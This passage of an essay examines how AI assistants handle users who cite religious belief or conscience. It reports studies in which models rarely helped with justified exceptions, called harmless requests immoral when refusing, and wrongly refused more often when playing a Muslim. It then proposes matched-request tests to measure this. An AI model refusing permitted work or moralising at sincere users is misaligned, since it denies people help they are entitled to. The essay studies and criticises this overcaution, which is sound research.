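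The models helped least often with justified exceptions to sound rules (22.7% of the time). That group includes conscientious objectors, such as a pacifist nurse who won't take part in a military exercise, but also people in emergencies and people breaking rules that hardly matter. So the result can't show how models treat conscientious objectors in particular.

These rates are probably much higher than a believer would encounter in ordinary use, because every request asked for help in breaking a rule. The models also had only the user's word for the facts, and the study doesn't separate doubt about the user's story from deference to the rule. But greater willingness to help wouldn't fix the problem by itself. The GPT-5.4 models helped with at most 10.8% of the justified requests, while Grok-4 helped with 58.0% of them but also with 33.5% of requests to break sound rules.

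The wording of a refusal can also hurt. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and found that most models usually justified refusing by calling the request wrong, rather than by citing a policy or an inability to help. Many of those requests deserved the criticism, but a sincere believer who gets the same response to a harmless request is told that her religious duty is immoral. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which people responded better to safe general information than to a bare refusal.

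Extra refusals may also affect some faiths more than others. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 small and medium-sized open models by telling them to play a particular kind of person and rate how polite or offensive a text was. The models wrongly refused 8.33% of the time when playing a Muslim, 5.62% when playing a Christian and 4.49% when playing an atheist. These models are now old, and such refusals had almost disappeared in the newest Llama and Qwen models in the study. Playing a Muslim is also different from answering one. Even so, a developer who made an assistant more suspicious would need to check whether it refused users of some faiths more than others.

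### Leaving nothing to gain by lying

An assistant can avoid much of this conflict by giving everyone the same safe help, as OpenAI's safe-completion training encourages. Suppose the assistant leaves out the risky part of an answer. The rest is worth 8 instead of 10 to each of the 40 sincere users, and does neither good nor harm when anyone else gets it. The total benefit is 320, no matter how many of the 200 would lie. Crediting every claim would bring 400 if nobody lied, but one liar would reduce that to 310.

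The advantage depends on how much the safe answer is worth to a believer. If it is worth only 2, the total is 80, and crediting every claim does better until a fourth person lies. The safe answer is worth little to the old woman who has taken the vow of *sallekhana*. But a liar making the same request could die, so the safe answer's low value to her doesn't make it right to credit her claim.

Another response is to offer help that only a sincere user would want. The assistant can't give the choir leader the full lyrics, but it can help her find the publisher and ask about a licence for her congregation. Someone who wants free lyrics has no use for that. A man preparing for Eid may be glad to learn how to find a halal slaughterhouse or hire an experienced butcher, which wouldn't help someone who wants to hurt a sheep. The offer suits the believer less well if he wanted to make the sacrifice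 himself.

The assistant can also help a user apply to someone who can check the claim. Experience with medical exemptions suggests that this greatly reduces false claims, but only if someone actually checks them. If the care-home nurse's employer accepts every letter it receives, helping her apply rewards a lie just as granting the exemption would. An outside check is also slow, and a believer in a hostile family or country may have nobody safe to ask.

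### A test with matched requests

A developer could measure how much a stated belief affects a model's willingness to help by sending it the same request with and without the belief. Kadous and colleagues used a similar design, but they scored how well the advice fitted the user's tradition, not whether the model helped. The test would need requests that models sometimes refuse or answer evasively, but that would be safe to answer fully even if every stated belief were false. These could involve things that people of several religions and of none do, such as a healthy adult planning a one-day fast or a family keeping a relative's body at home overnight before the funeral.

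For the fast, the versions might differ only in one added sentence:

| Version | Added sentence |
|---|---|
| No reason | None |
| Religious | "I'm Jewish, and fasting is part of my faith," with matching versions for a Muslim, a Hindu and an Orthodox Christian |
| Secular ethics | "I fast once a year in solidarity with people who go hungry, and it's a matter of conscience for me" |
| Ordinary reason | "I've never fasted before and I'm curious what it's like" |

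The test includes an ordinary reason, such as curiosity, because a model may become more helpful when given any explanation. If citing curiosity helps as much as citing Judaism, the model isn't giving special credit to belief. The test also needs several faiths, because models don't treat them alike. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* asked 20 models about conversions between 14 religious and non-religious identities. The identities involved accounted for about 30% of the variation in how encouraging the answers were. The models also differed in which faiths they favoured, so results from one model may not apply to another.

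The people or models scoring the answers should not know which version produced them. Kadous and colleagues hid this from their judges, but hiding it here would also require removing any mention of the belief from the answers. The scorers could record whether the model helped fully, partly or not at all, and whether it criticised the user.

Suppose a model helped fully with 60% of requests that included no stated belief and 70% of requests that included one. The researchers would need about 350 answers to each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming the answers are independent. Answers to the same request tend to be alike, so testing many different requests would be more informative than repeating a few requests hundreds of times.

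A liar can type the same words as a believer, so lying could get a user whatever extra help the test measures. The test can't measure how many people would lie to get that help. A developer could estimate this by counting how often users repeat a refused request with a belief added, before and after its AI starts crediting such claims. It could count these requests across all users without keeping a record of anyone's religion. Any increase would include some sincere believers who hadn't mentioned their faith when it made no difference, as may have been the case with some of Vermont's parents.
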